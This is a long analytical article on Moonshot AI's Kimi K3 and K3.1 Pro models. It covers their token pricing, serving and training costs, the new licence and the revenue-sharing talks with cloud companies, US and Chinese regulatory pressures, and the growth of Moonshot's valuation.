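Moonshot launched K3 at $3 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $15 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). K2.6 cost $0.95 and $4. The output price almost quadrupled, while the number of parameters used per token roughly tripled from K2 to K3, so higher running costs may explain most of the increase.

K3.1 Pro is a third cheaper than K3, at $2 and $10. *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), from the billing software company Solvimon, still listed K3 at its launch price on 25 November, so K3, the weaker model, now costs 50% more than K3.1 Pro. The table's price for Claude Opus 5.5 is inferred from Willison's remark that K3.1 Pro costs half as much.

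| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | $0.95 | $4 |
| Kimi K3 | $3 | $15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 | $10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro Highspeed | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |

Moonshot's best model, K3.1 Pro, now costs the same as the mid-priced models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot used to sell its best model for a small fraction of what American companies charged.

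Highspeed is the same model running two to three times faster. Operators can speed up each user's answer by putting fewer users in a batch, but the machine then produces fewer tokens in total, so each token costs more. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* prices batch requests, which don't need an immediate answer, at 60% of the standard rate.

According to the same page, Moonshot plans to retire the cheaper K2 models by the end of December, and new customers have been unable to buy them since 31 October. Customers who move from K2.6 to K3.1 Pro will pay about twice as much for input and two and a half times as much for output. Those who would rather keep K2.6 may be able to buy it from a hosting company, since its weights are public.

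### Why the price of a task is different

Customers usually care about the cost of completing a task, which depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used. If one model costs $10 per million output tokens and uses 100,000 of them to fix a bug, the fix costs $1. If another costs $15 per million but uses only 50,000, the same fix costs 75 cents.

At launch, K3 cost $0.94 per task on one measure. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, K3 cost $2.03 per task, half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered slightly more questions correctly. On Moonshot's own programming test, K3 scored four points below Claude Fable 5 at 38% of the cost. Both comparisons come from Moonshot's technical report, and Moonshot could choose which comparisons to publish.

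K3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and customers can't turn this off. They can choose low, high or maximum effort, with maximum as the default. Most AI services bill reasoning as output, so a customer who keeps the default may pay for many more tokens than appear in the answer.

Caching often matters even more. A coding agent might make 20 requests to K3 to finish a task, resending an average of 50,000 tokens and receiving 1,000 each time. Without caching, the million input tokens would cost $3 and the 20,000 output tokens $0.30.

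Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for cached input, and the company reports that more than 90% of input in coding work is cached. At 90%, the million input tokens cost $0.57, and the whole task costs $0.87 instead of $3.30. A hosting company with the same prices but a worse cache would cost this customer far more.

### What it costs to serve K3

The cost of running a model depends on the price of the machine and how much text it produces:

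**Cost per million tokens = machine cost per hour ÷ tokens produced per hour × 1,000,000**

Suppose a machine with eight recent chips costs $60 an hour, or $7.50 per chip, and produces 5,000 output tokens a second across all its users. That is 18 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $3.33 per million. At only 1,000 tokens a second, the cost rises to $16.67 per million, more than Moonshot charges for K3's output.

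The $60 rent and most of the speeds in the table are assumptions. Two of the speeds are those at which sales of output tokens alone would cover the rent. The slowest speed, about 113 tokens a second, is what LMSYS (2026) measured when K3 handled one request at a time. LMSYS is the group behind SGLang, another program for running models.

| Output tokens per second, all users combined | Cost per million at $60 an hour | Compared with Moonshot's output price |
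|---|---|---|
| 113 (one request at a time) | $147 | About ten times K3's price |
| 1,000 | $16.67 | Above K3's price |
| 1,111 | $15.00 | Equal to K3's price |
| 1,667 | $10.00 | Equal to K3.1 Pro's price |
| 5,000 | $3.33 | A third of K3.1 Pro's price |

Serving one customer at a time would lose a lot of money, but many customers can share a machine. At launch, a K3 user received about 62 tokens a second. At that speed, a machine would need to serve about 18 users at once to reach 1,111 tokens a second, and about 80 to reach 5,000.

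Moonshot's price cut in October raised the speed it needs by half. K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3, so its tokens should cost about as much to produce on the same machines. Unless Moonshot has cut the cost of serving the model, it now earns less on each token and must sell many more tokens to make the same profit.

The formula leaves out idle time and revenue from input. The machine costs $60 an hour even when nobody is using it, so if it is idle half the time, the cost rises from $3.33 to $6.67. But Moonshot also charges for input, which brings in $0.57 in the coding agent example, compared with $0.30 for output. Reading a token takes much less machine time than writing one, and reusing a cached token takes almost none, so an operator can make money on coding agents even when its output price barely covers the rent.

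Hosting companies' prices are indirect evidence of what K3 costs to run. Doubleword's *Kimi K3* lists the model at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for immediate answers, the same as Moonshot, and at $1.50 and $7.50 for requests it can finish overnight. Doubleword may be selling at a loss to attract customers, but if it isn't, it can produce a million output tokens for less than $7.50, at least on machines that would otherwise stand idle. Moonshot's own costs could be higher, since its chips may cost more or run more slowly.

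### The July subscription pause

On 19 July, three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions. Requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecasts and nearly reached the limit of its computing capacity (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge*). Moonshot devoted its available computing power to existing subscribers, who kept all their benefits.

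Moonshot said it was adding capacity as fast as it could and would reopen subscriptions gradually as new machines arrived. According to 魏 (2026), in *Kimi致歉*, the company also planned to sell new subscribers its programming tool, Kimi Code, separately from the rest of Kimi so that it could match computing power more closely to demand. Sales had resumed by October.

In the notice, Moonshot announced no limits for API customers, who brought in about 70% of its revenue. It had good reason to turn away subscribers first, because when chips are short, heavy subscribers use capacity that it could sell for more through the API. An API customer pays $45 for three million output tokens of K3, while someone on the cheapest subscription might use as many for $19. Programmers tend to be the heaviest users, which probably explains the plan to sell Kimi Code separately.

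Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, linked the pause to China's difficulty in getting AI chips. The pause alone is weak evidence for that, because Moonshot's daily revenue rose at least sixfold after the launch and few companies anywhere keep enough spare machines for such a jump. Better evidence of a lasting shortage is that API customers had already used up Moonshot's capacity early in the year, after the release of K2.5, and that Moonshot described its computing power as limited when it announced the K3 weights.

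腾讯科技 estimates that Moonshot has several thousand chips comparable to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which dates from 2022. It doubts that Moonshot has many of Nvidia's newer systems, which link 72 chips to work almost as one. If that is right, Moonshot has few of the machines that suit K3 best, and some hosting companies outside China can run the model more cheaply than Moonshot can.

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, eight days after the pause began, so customers it lacked the capacity to serve could then use K3 elsewhere.

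### What K3 cost to train

Moonshot's 47-page technical report explains in detail how the company trained K3. It omits the number and type of chips used in the main training run, the number of training tokens and the total chip-hours, according to 腾讯科技. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate what the training cost.

The cost of training K3 can be roughly estimated by assuming a token count, a chip speed and an hourly price. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so K3 needed about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations if Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens. A Hopper chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would take 13 million hours, which would cost $26 million at $2 an hour. With 5,000 such chips, the run would last about three and a half months.

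The token count, speed and rent are all guesses, and twice as many tokens would double the cost. But the final run was probably a small part of Moonshot's spending. Even three times the estimate would be about a tenth of the company's revenue for the year, which might reach $740 million.

The $26 million leaves out failed experiments, salaries and everything Moonshot did after the main run. *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* (许, 2026) reports that Moonshot created 51,219,741 sandboxes during training and testing to teach K3 to use a computer. A sandbox is a temporary, isolated computer where the model can install software and run programs without damaging anything. Each one could sit idle up to 98% of the time, waiting for the model's next instruction, so Moonshot built a system that freezes idle sandboxes and resumes them in as little as 49 milliseconds.

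Moonshot also trained nine specialist versions of K3, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of effort, then trained a single model to imitate them all. K3.1 Pro needed much more reinforcement learning. Later training of this kind may come to cost more than the main run.

Moonshot says its new methods get about 2.5 times as much capability as K2's from the same computing power. If so, training an equally good model with K2's methods would have taken about 2.5 times as much computing power. The technical report makes the new methods available to Moonshot's competitors.

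Moonshot will have to disclose its total research spending and its profit or loss in the prospectus for its planned listing. The prospectus should also show how much Moonshot spends on inference, and therefore whether it made money on K3 at $15 per million output tokens and whether it makes money on K3.1 Pro at $10.

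## The Kimi K3 licence and the 30% Moonshot asks of cloud companies

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026 under a new licence that requires most hosting companies to sign an agreement with Moonshot before they sell the model. A month later, Reuters reported that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3. Such agreements let Moonshot earn money from customers it doesn't have the chips to serve, but they are also something the US government can prohibit.

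### What the licence requires

Moonshot AI's licence for K3 begins much like the MIT License. Anyone may use, copy, change and sell the model free of charge, as long as they keep the copyright notice and obey the law. Large businesses must meet two further conditions, one on hosting the model and one on displaying its name.

The hosting condition applies to "Model as a Service", which means letting outsiders use a language model with meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. A company that runs such a business, or has an affiliate that does, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once the whole group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 consecutive months. The licence doesn't set a price for the agreement.

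The $20 million threshold counts all sales by a company and its affiliates, not only sales of K3, so a large company can't avoid the condition by hosting K3 through a small subsidiary. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every company that resells models has already passed it.

An independent start-up could stay below the limit. At the $7.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the 64 linked chips that Moonshot recommends for K3 cost about $4.2 million a year to rent. A start-up could rent two such sets, charge its customers twice what it pays in rent, and take in less than $17 million a year.

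Companies above the threshold need the agreement before they use K3 "for any commercial purpose", not just for hosting. Google, which sells access to models, would therefore need Moonshot's consent to build K3 into a shopping app, while a retailer of the same size that doesn't sell such access would not.

The licence requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display "Kimi K3" on its user interface.

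Neither condition applies to customers who use K3 through Moonshot's own products or through "certified inference partners", the hosting companies Moonshot has approved. Internal use is also exempt, but only if no third party receives the model, its outputs or its capabilities. A bank that uses K3 to search its own files clearly qualifies, but a cloud company whose programmers use K3 to write software for sale may not, because the code it sells is an output of the model.

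K2's licence added only the name condition to the MIT text, according to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences. The K3 licence is no longer labelled a modified MIT licence, as Willison (2026) pointed out on the day of the release.

| Use of the model | Kimi K2 licence (July 2025) | Kimi K3 licence (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a company | Free | Free |
| Selling access to the model | Free | Requires an agreement if the group's revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months |
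| In a very large product | Must display "Kimi K2" | Must display "Kimi K3", unless the product uses a certified partner |
| In a smaller product | Free | Free, unless the company also sells access to models and exceeds the $20 million limit |

K3.1 Pro probably carries the same terms, because dropping the hosting condition would have let cloud companies sell a better model than K3 without paying Moonshot, only weeks after it had begun charging them. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports the release but doesn't describe the licence, and Moonshot could have chosen different terms.

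### Whether K3 is still open

K3 is an open-weight model, but it wouldn't be open source even if Moonshot published its training data and code. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software doesn't allow a licence to discriminate between kinds of business, and the K3 licence sets different terms for companies that sell access to models. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight".

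Even K2's milder licence was disputed. In July 2025 Stef asked the Open Source Initiative's discussion list about the licence's requirement to display "Kimi K2", in a post titled *A new kind of badgeware license?* ("Badgeware" is software whose users must show its maker's name.) Some people on other forums had already argued that the requirement was incompatible with the Open Source Definition.

The change from K2 to K3 makes almost no difference to a university, a hospital or a manufacturer, which can still run the model on its own machines without paying Moonshot. It restricts companies that made money by selling Moonshot's earlier models, such as Amazon. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced in February that cloud customers could use Kimi K2.5 on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to models. According to a discussion on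 Hacker News, K2.5's licence contained only the name condition, so Amazon could sell the model without owing Moonshot a share.

### The talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Reuters first reported the talks on 26 August, citing three people familiar with them. The Jerusalem Post carries the full text as *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*. Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3-related services on Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's clouds, in line with the terms it had outlined to other major users of the model. The talks were at an early stage. The three companies declined to comment, and Moonshot did not respond.

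One of the sources listed three unresolved issues: how to split the revenue, who could see which data, and how to audit the number of tokens. If Amazon runs K3 on its own machines, only Amazon knows how many tokens its customers buy, so Moonshot has to trust Amazon's count or get permission to check it. An audit may require usage records that a cloud company's customers expect it to keep private, particularly from a Chinese company.

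The two sides may also have disagreed about what "K3-related" covers. A customer can buy K3's output by the token, or rent machines from Amazon and install K3 on them. HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*, which appears to be a repost of an Amazon guide, explains two ways to install it. A customer who runs K3 this way only for internal use needs no agreement with Moonshot, but still pays Amazon for the machines. If the 30% applies only to sales by the token, Amazon can avoid paying it whenever a customer is willing to install K3.

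Microsoft's customers could already use K3 by the time of the talks. In July, TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that the hosting company Fireworks AI was offering the model on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models. The licence does not count "mere relaying of requests" to a model hosted by someone else as Model as a Service. If Microsoft only passes requests on to Fireworks, Fireworks is the company that needs the agreement. Microsoft therefore had less reason to accept 30% than a company with no other way to offer K3.

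### What Moonshot has signed

Amazon added K3 to Bedrock in September. TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* reported on 21 September that this put the revenue-sharing arrangement into effect, and that Moonshot's share depends on how much customers use the model. Moonshot had reached a similar agreement with Alibaba Cloud and was working on others with several cloud companies outside China.

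Yicai's *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (2026) gave almost the same account eleven minutes later, so the two reports probably share a source. Neither gives the percentage or names a completed deal with Microsoft or Google. Moonshot wanted "up to 30%" at the start of the talks. Amazon may have agreed to 30%, but a customer that large can usually negotiate a lower rate.

The Amazon deal is better evidence of the licence's value than the Alibaba deal, because Alibaba, as a Moonshot shareholder, benefits when Moonshot's revenue grows. But Amazon had done business with Moonshot before. IT168, a Chinese technology site, reported in a promotional article in July that Moonshot had started selling through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for business software.

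Smaller companies signed earlier, including some cloud platforms and Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company listed in Hong Kong. Chinasoft announced its agreement in July but did not disclose the split, according to The Jerusalem Post.

### What a 30% share is worth

If a cloud company earns $100 million in a year from selling access to K3 and pays Moonshot 30%, Moonshot receives $30 million and has almost no costs on those sales.

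If Moonshot made the same $100 million in sales itself at a gross margin of 40%, it would keep $40 million, $10 million more than from its 30% share. At a margin of 20%, it would keep $20 million. Direct sales therefore pay better only if Moonshot's gross margin is above 30%, and the company has not published its margin.

Direct sales also require chips. At a 40% margin, $100 million in sales means $60 million in inference costs, which pays for about 900 recent chips running all year at $7.50 an hour each. Moonshot ran short of computing capacity in July, so for many customers its realistic choice was between taking a 30% share from a cloud company and making no sale.

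A deal with a cloud company can still cost Moonshot money if it draws away customers who would have bought directly. At a 40% margin, Moonshot loses $40 million of gross profit for every $100 million in direct sales it gives up, and gains $30 million for every $100 million of K3 sales the cloud company makes. The deal increases Moonshot's gross profit as long as less than 75% of the cloud company's K3 sales are to customers taken from Moonshot. The table gives the limit for other margins.

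| Moonshot's gross margin on direct sales | What Moonshot keeps from $100 million in direct sales | Largest share of hosted sales that can come from its own customers before it loses money |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $20 million | No limit |
| 30% | $30 million | 100% |
| 40% | $40 million | 75% |
| 60% | $60 million | 50% |

This calculation assumes that Moonshot's chips would sit idle after the customers left. As long as chips are scarce, Moonshot can use them to serve other customers, so it loses less than calculated.

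Sales through cloud companies add less than direct sales to the revenue figures that Moonshot gives investors. If Moonshot counts only its own share, $100 million of sales through Amazon adds $30 million to annualized revenue, compared with $100 million for the same sales made directly. Cloud companies would have to sell $333 million of K3 a year to add $100 million to Moonshot's revenue, and $333 million is about a third of Moonshot's annualized revenue in August. But Moonshot's share has a gross margin close to 100%, so a dollar of it is worth more to the company than a dollar of API sales.

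### What is left for hosting companies

On the day Moonshot published the weights, seven companies were already selling K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosts. Willison noted that most of them charged the same prices as Moonshot. Few companies could download 1.56 terabytes and get the model running in a few hours, so some of the seven had probably made arrangements with Moonshot beforehand.

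A revenue share reduces the cost advantage that hosts have over the developer. At $15 per million output tokens, a host that pays 30% gives Moonshot $4.50 and keeps $10.50. If the host rents an eight-chip machine for $60 an hour, it has to produce about 1,590 output tokens a second to cover the rent from output alone, up from 1,111 without the share.

The matching prices don't prove that the hosts were paying 30%. Demand for K3 far exceeded supply in July, and a company that can sell everything it produces at $15 has no reason to charge less.

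Moonshot's later price cut makes a 30% share harder for hosts to absorb. If a host matches Moonshot's price of $10 per million tokens for K3.1 Pro, it pays Moonshot $3 and keeps $7, so the same machine has to produce about 2,380 tokens a second to cover its cost. A host with efficient machines and plenty of customers can do that. At 5,000 tokens a second, each million tokens costs $3.33 to produce, which leaves $3.67 for staff, idle time and profit. At K3's price of $15, the host would have had $7.17 left.

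Hosts have not disclosed what they earn from Kimi or how much of it they pass on to Moonshot. Databricks, which sells data and AI software to large companies, may have a private contract with Moonshot that goes beyond the public licence. In its terms of use, Databricks calls the Kimi models it offers "proprietary" and forbids customers to use the models' output to build or improve a competing AI system. The K3 licence has no such ban. Databricks' terms don't mention payment.

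### Cursor's Composer 2 and Harvey's Tenet

A company can also build its own product on Kimi and sell it. Cursor used Kimi to build Composer 2, the model in its programming tool, and Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, used it to build Tenet. Neither company has disclosed what, if anything, it paid Moonshot.

In March 2026, Hacker News users discussed whether Cursor had to display "Kimi K2.5" in its product. K2.5's licence required this of any product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, which Cursor had almost certainly passed. The forum is a weak source for what Cursor and Moonshot had agreed, and a private agreement could have replaced the public terms. But the public licence did not require Cursor to pay anything, however much it earned from Composer 2.

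The K3 licence wouldn't require payment from most such companies either. Its payment requirement excludes end-user products in which the model is "solely embedded within specific features or harnesses". A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools. A programming assistant or a contract-review program would qualify for the exclusion. If Harvey ran a K3-based product on its own machines and didn't sell access to models separately, its only obligation to Moonshot would be to display the name, and only if the product was large enough.

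Moonshot can still earn money from these products indirectly. If Harvey buys K3's answers from a host that pays Moonshot 30%, Moonshot receives $30 of every $100 Harvey spends there. It gets no share of what Harvey's customers pay. If law firms paid Harvey $1,000 for work that used $100 worth of answers, Moonshot's $30 would be 3% of the final price.

Under the exemption for certified partners, a very large product that would otherwise have to display "Kimi K3" can leave the name out if its maker buys from a certified host. This gives companies that don't want to advertise a Chinese model inside their product a reason to use a host that pays Moonshot instead of running the weights themselves.

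### Whether Moonshot can enforce the licence

Moonshot can easily find a company that sells K3 under the K3 name, since hosts advertise the models they offer. One that has trained K3 further and renamed it would be much harder to find. The licence also covers such derivative works, but Moonshot would have to prove that the model came from K3, perhaps by comparing its answers with K3's or by getting a court to order the company to hand over its weights.

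The licence also lacks terms that a company needs to collect money. It sets no price, penalty or choice of court, and it gives Moonshot no right to inspect a host's records. Those terms have to come from the separate agreement, so the licence mainly gives Moonshot a way to get hosts to negotiate.

If a host refused to sign, Moonshot could claim that the host had copied K3 without permission. Its case would depend partly on whether copyright protects a model's weights. It may not in the United States, where copyright requires a human author, because an algorithm sets the weights during training. Moonshot could argue instead that anyone who downloads K3 accepts the licence as a contract, but a host in another country might ignore a court judgment.

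Large cloud companies are unlikely to test these arguments. Their customers expect them to have the rights to what they sell, and a lawsuit could cost them more than the share. They also want Moonshot's next model. Moonshot sold K3 and K3.1 Pro only through its own services for about 11 days before publishing the weights, and it could offer partners earlier access or help with setup. A small host that competes mainly on price has less to lose by not paying.

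A host can also stay with an older model. K2.5's weights remain public under their original licence, and Moonshot can't add a revenue share to that licence. Moonshot therefore has to make its new models clearly better than its old ones to keep hosts paying.

### US accusations and Moonshot's replies

The US government could stop the payments from American cloud companies. On 21 July, five days after K3's launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that Chinese companies that stole American technology could be sanctioned and put on a trade blacklist. The next day Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of developing K3 by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable model, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Distillation means training one model on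 the answers of another, usually stronger, model.

Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance and told the National Business Daily that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, The Jerusalem Post reports. K3's efficient attention and 896 experts are innovations, but Moonshot could have designed them and still trained K3 on some of Fable's answers. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because Kratsios did not publish the information he said the government had about the distillation, and Moonshot has not published K3's training data.

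Kratsios also said that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US rules bar from export to China, and had access to GB300 chips in Thailand, possibly for training. Moonshot doesn't address this accusation in its reply about architecture or in its technical report. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House's account, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*, but Nvidia has an interest in showing that its chips don't reach banned customers.

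If the accusation about Thailand is true, Moonshot has better hardware than the several thousand older chips that 腾讯科技 estimated, and may be able to serve K3 more cheaply. It could also lose that hardware if the US government presses the owners of the Thai servers. Moonshot's models don't depend entirely on Nvidia, at least for inference. TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for running K3.1 Pro on its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems.

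### How the licence makes K3 easier to restrict

By late July, people in Silicon Valley were debating whether the United States should ban Chinese open-weight models, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). Banning the weights themselves would be legally difficult. Peter Harrell, an export-control expert and former Biden administration official cited by Interconnected, considers it unclear whether courts would let the government prohibit Americans from using a freely downloaded model. Courts might treat the download as an exchange of information, which is exempt from some of the government's powers over foreign trade.

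A contract with Moonshot is easier to prohibit than a download of its model. The Commerce Department can block transactions in information and communications technology with companies from "foreign adversary" countries if it considers them a risk to national security. A host that downloaded K2 and never spoke to Moonshot could argue that there was no transaction, but Interconnected points out that a host with a signed K3 agreement can hardly do so. Sanctions would have an even more direct effect, because Americans may not do business with a sanctioned company, which plainly rules out paying it a share of revenue.

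US sanctions on Moonshot would prohibit the agreement that large American hosts need to sell K3 under its licence. These hosts would have to stop selling K3 or break the licence, though Moonshot might have trouble suing them in an American court. K2.5 would remain available because its licence doesn't require an agreement. American companies that run K3 internally could probably continue to do so.

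Amazon had added K3 to Bedrock by September despite the threats. Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic, whose model Moonshot allegedly copied, so they have reasons to be cautious, but they also want to offer what their customers want. People's Daily Online's *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026), a reprint from the state-run Global Times, presented the talks as proof that American companies didn't share Washington's view of Chinese AI. The cloud companies' interest shows demand for K3 but has no bearing on whether the accusations are true.

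### China's draft export controls

Moonshot also needs Beijing's permission for some kinds of business abroad, and may soon need it for more. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or API. Moonshot could therefore keep selling Kimi subscriptions and API access to customers abroad.

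The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. K3's weights and technical report came out in July, so Amazon's copy should be exempt if regulators count an open-weight release as open source. They probably will, since the Beijing government calls K3 open source. Future open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process.

Moonshot might need a full export licence to give Amazon a model that it had not released, or one adapted specially for Amazon's customers, because the exemption for public technology would not apply. The draft therefore makes it easier for Moonshot to publish the weights than to sell a closed model to foreign cloud companies.

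ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that even before the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared, so the new rules did not delay that release for long, if they applied to it at all.

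## Moonshot's valuation, from $4.3 billion to $50 billion

Investors valued Moonshot at $4.3 billion in December 2025 and at about $50 billion in October 2026. Part of the increase is cash the investors put in, and most of the rest reflects revenue they expected Moonshot to earn later.

### The funding rounds

Moonshot raised $500 million in December 2025 from a group led by the venture capital firm IDG Capital that included Alibaba and Tencent. The round valued the company at $4.3 billion, only $1 billion more than in mid-2024, according to Sacra. Between those two valuations, Kimi had lost much of its audience to DeepSeek. Moonshot then raised money four more times in ten months.

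| Date | Amount | Investors | Valuation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $500 million | IDG Capital (lead), Alibaba, Tencent | $4.3 billion | Closed |
| February 2026 | More than $700 million | – | $10–12 billion | Closed by late March |
| March and April | Up to $1 billion | – | $18 billion | Sought |
| May | About $2 billion | Meituan (lead), China Mobile, CPE, Beijing AI Industry Fund | $20 billion post-money | Agreed in May, about to close on 8 June |
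| June | $1–2 billion | – | $30 billion pre-money | Sought |
| July | $3.5 billion | – | $31.5 billion pre-money, $35 billion post-money | Closed by 29 July |
| August to October | Undisclosed | – | About $50 billion pre-money | Reportedly closed in October |

The round at an $18 billion valuation probably never closed as a separate deal. BroadChain's *Kimi母公司月之暗面(Moonshot AI)考虑香港IPO,已接洽中金、高盛* (2026) reported in March that Moonshot wanted to raise up to $1 billion at about that valuation, and Invezz's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to drop offshore structure for IPO* (2026) reported in mid-April that it was still seeking the money. An $18 billion pre-money valuation plus the $2 billion from the May round makes $20 billion, so the earlier deal seems to have become the May round. Bloomberg Law's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) also called the June round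 Moonshot's third in six months, a count that doesn't include a separate round at $18 billion.

The new shareholders in the May round included two state-backed investors, China Mobile (a state-owned telephone company) and the Beijing AI Industry Fund, according to Yicai Global (2026).

Moonshot was looking for more money before the May round had closed, and news reports over the summer gave three different valuations for the next round. In early June Moonshot was seeking a pre-money valuation of $30 billion, and by the end of the month $31.5 billion. On 22 July Dina used the $31.5 billion figure, while Jiang (2026), in *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO*, cited a source who still put it at $30 billion. A week later Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion.

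These figures are consistent, since a pre-money valuation of $31.5 billion plus the $3.5 billion raised gives $35 billion, which must be the post-money figure. The $30 billion was either the opening price or a rounded number. Moonshot had set out to raise $1–2 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*, so investors put in at least $1.5 billion more than it first wanted.

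Moonshot told investors that its last round would close on 27 August, according to KrASIA, but the round was still open a week later when Reuters reported on the listing application. The post-money valuation is unknown because Moonshot has not disclosed how much it raised.

Between December and July, Moonshot raised about $6.7 billion, roughly nine times the $740 million it might earn in 2026. Each round gave new investors part of the company, 10% in both May and July, so the share price rose more slowly than the valuation. From December to the $50 billion round, the valuation rose almost twelvefold, while the share price rose about ninefold, assuming the December and February valuations were post-money.

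### What investors paid for each dollar of revenue

China Money Network's *China's Moonshot AI Prepares for $30 Billion IPO in Hong Kong* (2026) noted in July that a $30 billion valuation was 100 times Moonshot's annualized revenue. The multiple had been about the same since the winter.

| Valuation | Annualized revenue | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $10–12 billion (February) | $100 million (early March) | 100–120 |
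| $20 billion (May) | $200 million (April) | 100 |
| $30 billion (sought in June) | $300 million (June) | 100 |
| $35 billion (July) | $300 million (June) | 117 |
| $50 billion (August to October) | $1 billion (August) | 50 |
| $50 billion | $2 billion (target for December) | 25 |

Investors and Moonshot may have used 100 times revenue as a rule of thumb, raising the valuation whenever the company disclosed higher revenue. The pattern could also be a coincidence, because the revenue figures are round numbers and the valuations were negotiated.

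The multiple then halved because revenue more than tripled between June and August while the valuation rose 43%, from $35 billion to $50 billion. Investors had not become more cautious. Moonshot was already discussing the $50 billion price on 22 July, when its latest reported revenue was still $300 million. That price was 167 times reported revenue and about 28 times the roughly $1.8 billion a year implied by K3's first days. Buyers were guessing how much of that early demand would last.

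The July multiple of 117 is misleading for the same reason. It is based on June's revenue rate, but K3 had been on sale for nearly two weeks when the round closed, and Moonshot was earning far more by then. Using the revenue rate on the closing date would make the July multiple much lower and the fall from July to August much smaller.

A lower multiple also doesn't mean that Moonshot is closer to profit. A company that doubles its sales by selling tokens below cost halves its multiple and increases its losses. A $50 billion valuation isn't necessarily cheap at 50 times revenue either, because investors pay high multiples for fast growth and Moonshot expects its growth to slow. Its annualized revenue rose by more than 80% a month between June and August. Reaching $2 billion by the end of December would take growth of about 17% a month.

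Using the revenue Moonshot might actually earn in calendar 2026, the multiple is about 68.

### How Moonshot compares with its rivals

Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Within the next three months, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed their revenue when they announced large funding rounds. Early 2026 therefore allows a fairly even comparison.

| Company | Date in 2026 | Valuation | Revenue | Multiple |
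|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | First day of trading, January | About $7.4 billion | About $100 million in 2025 | About 70 |
| MiniMax | First day of trading, January | About $13.5 billion | $79 million in 2025 | About 170 |
| Moonshot | February | $10–12 billion | $100 million annualized in early March | 100–120 |
| Anthropic | February | $380 billion | $14 billion annualized | 27 |
| OpenAI | March | $852 billion | $24 billion annualized | 36 |

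Zhipu's and MiniMax's multiples would be lower if calculated on annualized revenue, because both companies were growing. Even so, investors were paying several times as much for a dollar of Moonshot's revenue as for a dollar of Anthropic's. They had some reason to, because a company with $100 million in annual revenue can grow tenfold much more easily than one with $14 billion, and Moonshot did so by August.

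Zhipu's share price then rose far faster than its revenue could have. By 8 June the company was worth $80 billion, more than ten times its value on the first day, according to *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026). By comparison, Moonshot would have looked cheap to an investor at $30 billion. Zhipu's value had fallen to $66 billion by early September, China Money Network reported. At Moonshot's multiple of 50, that value would require annualized revenue of $1.3 billion. Even if Zhipu's revenue had grown to five times its 2025 level, its multiple would still be above 130.

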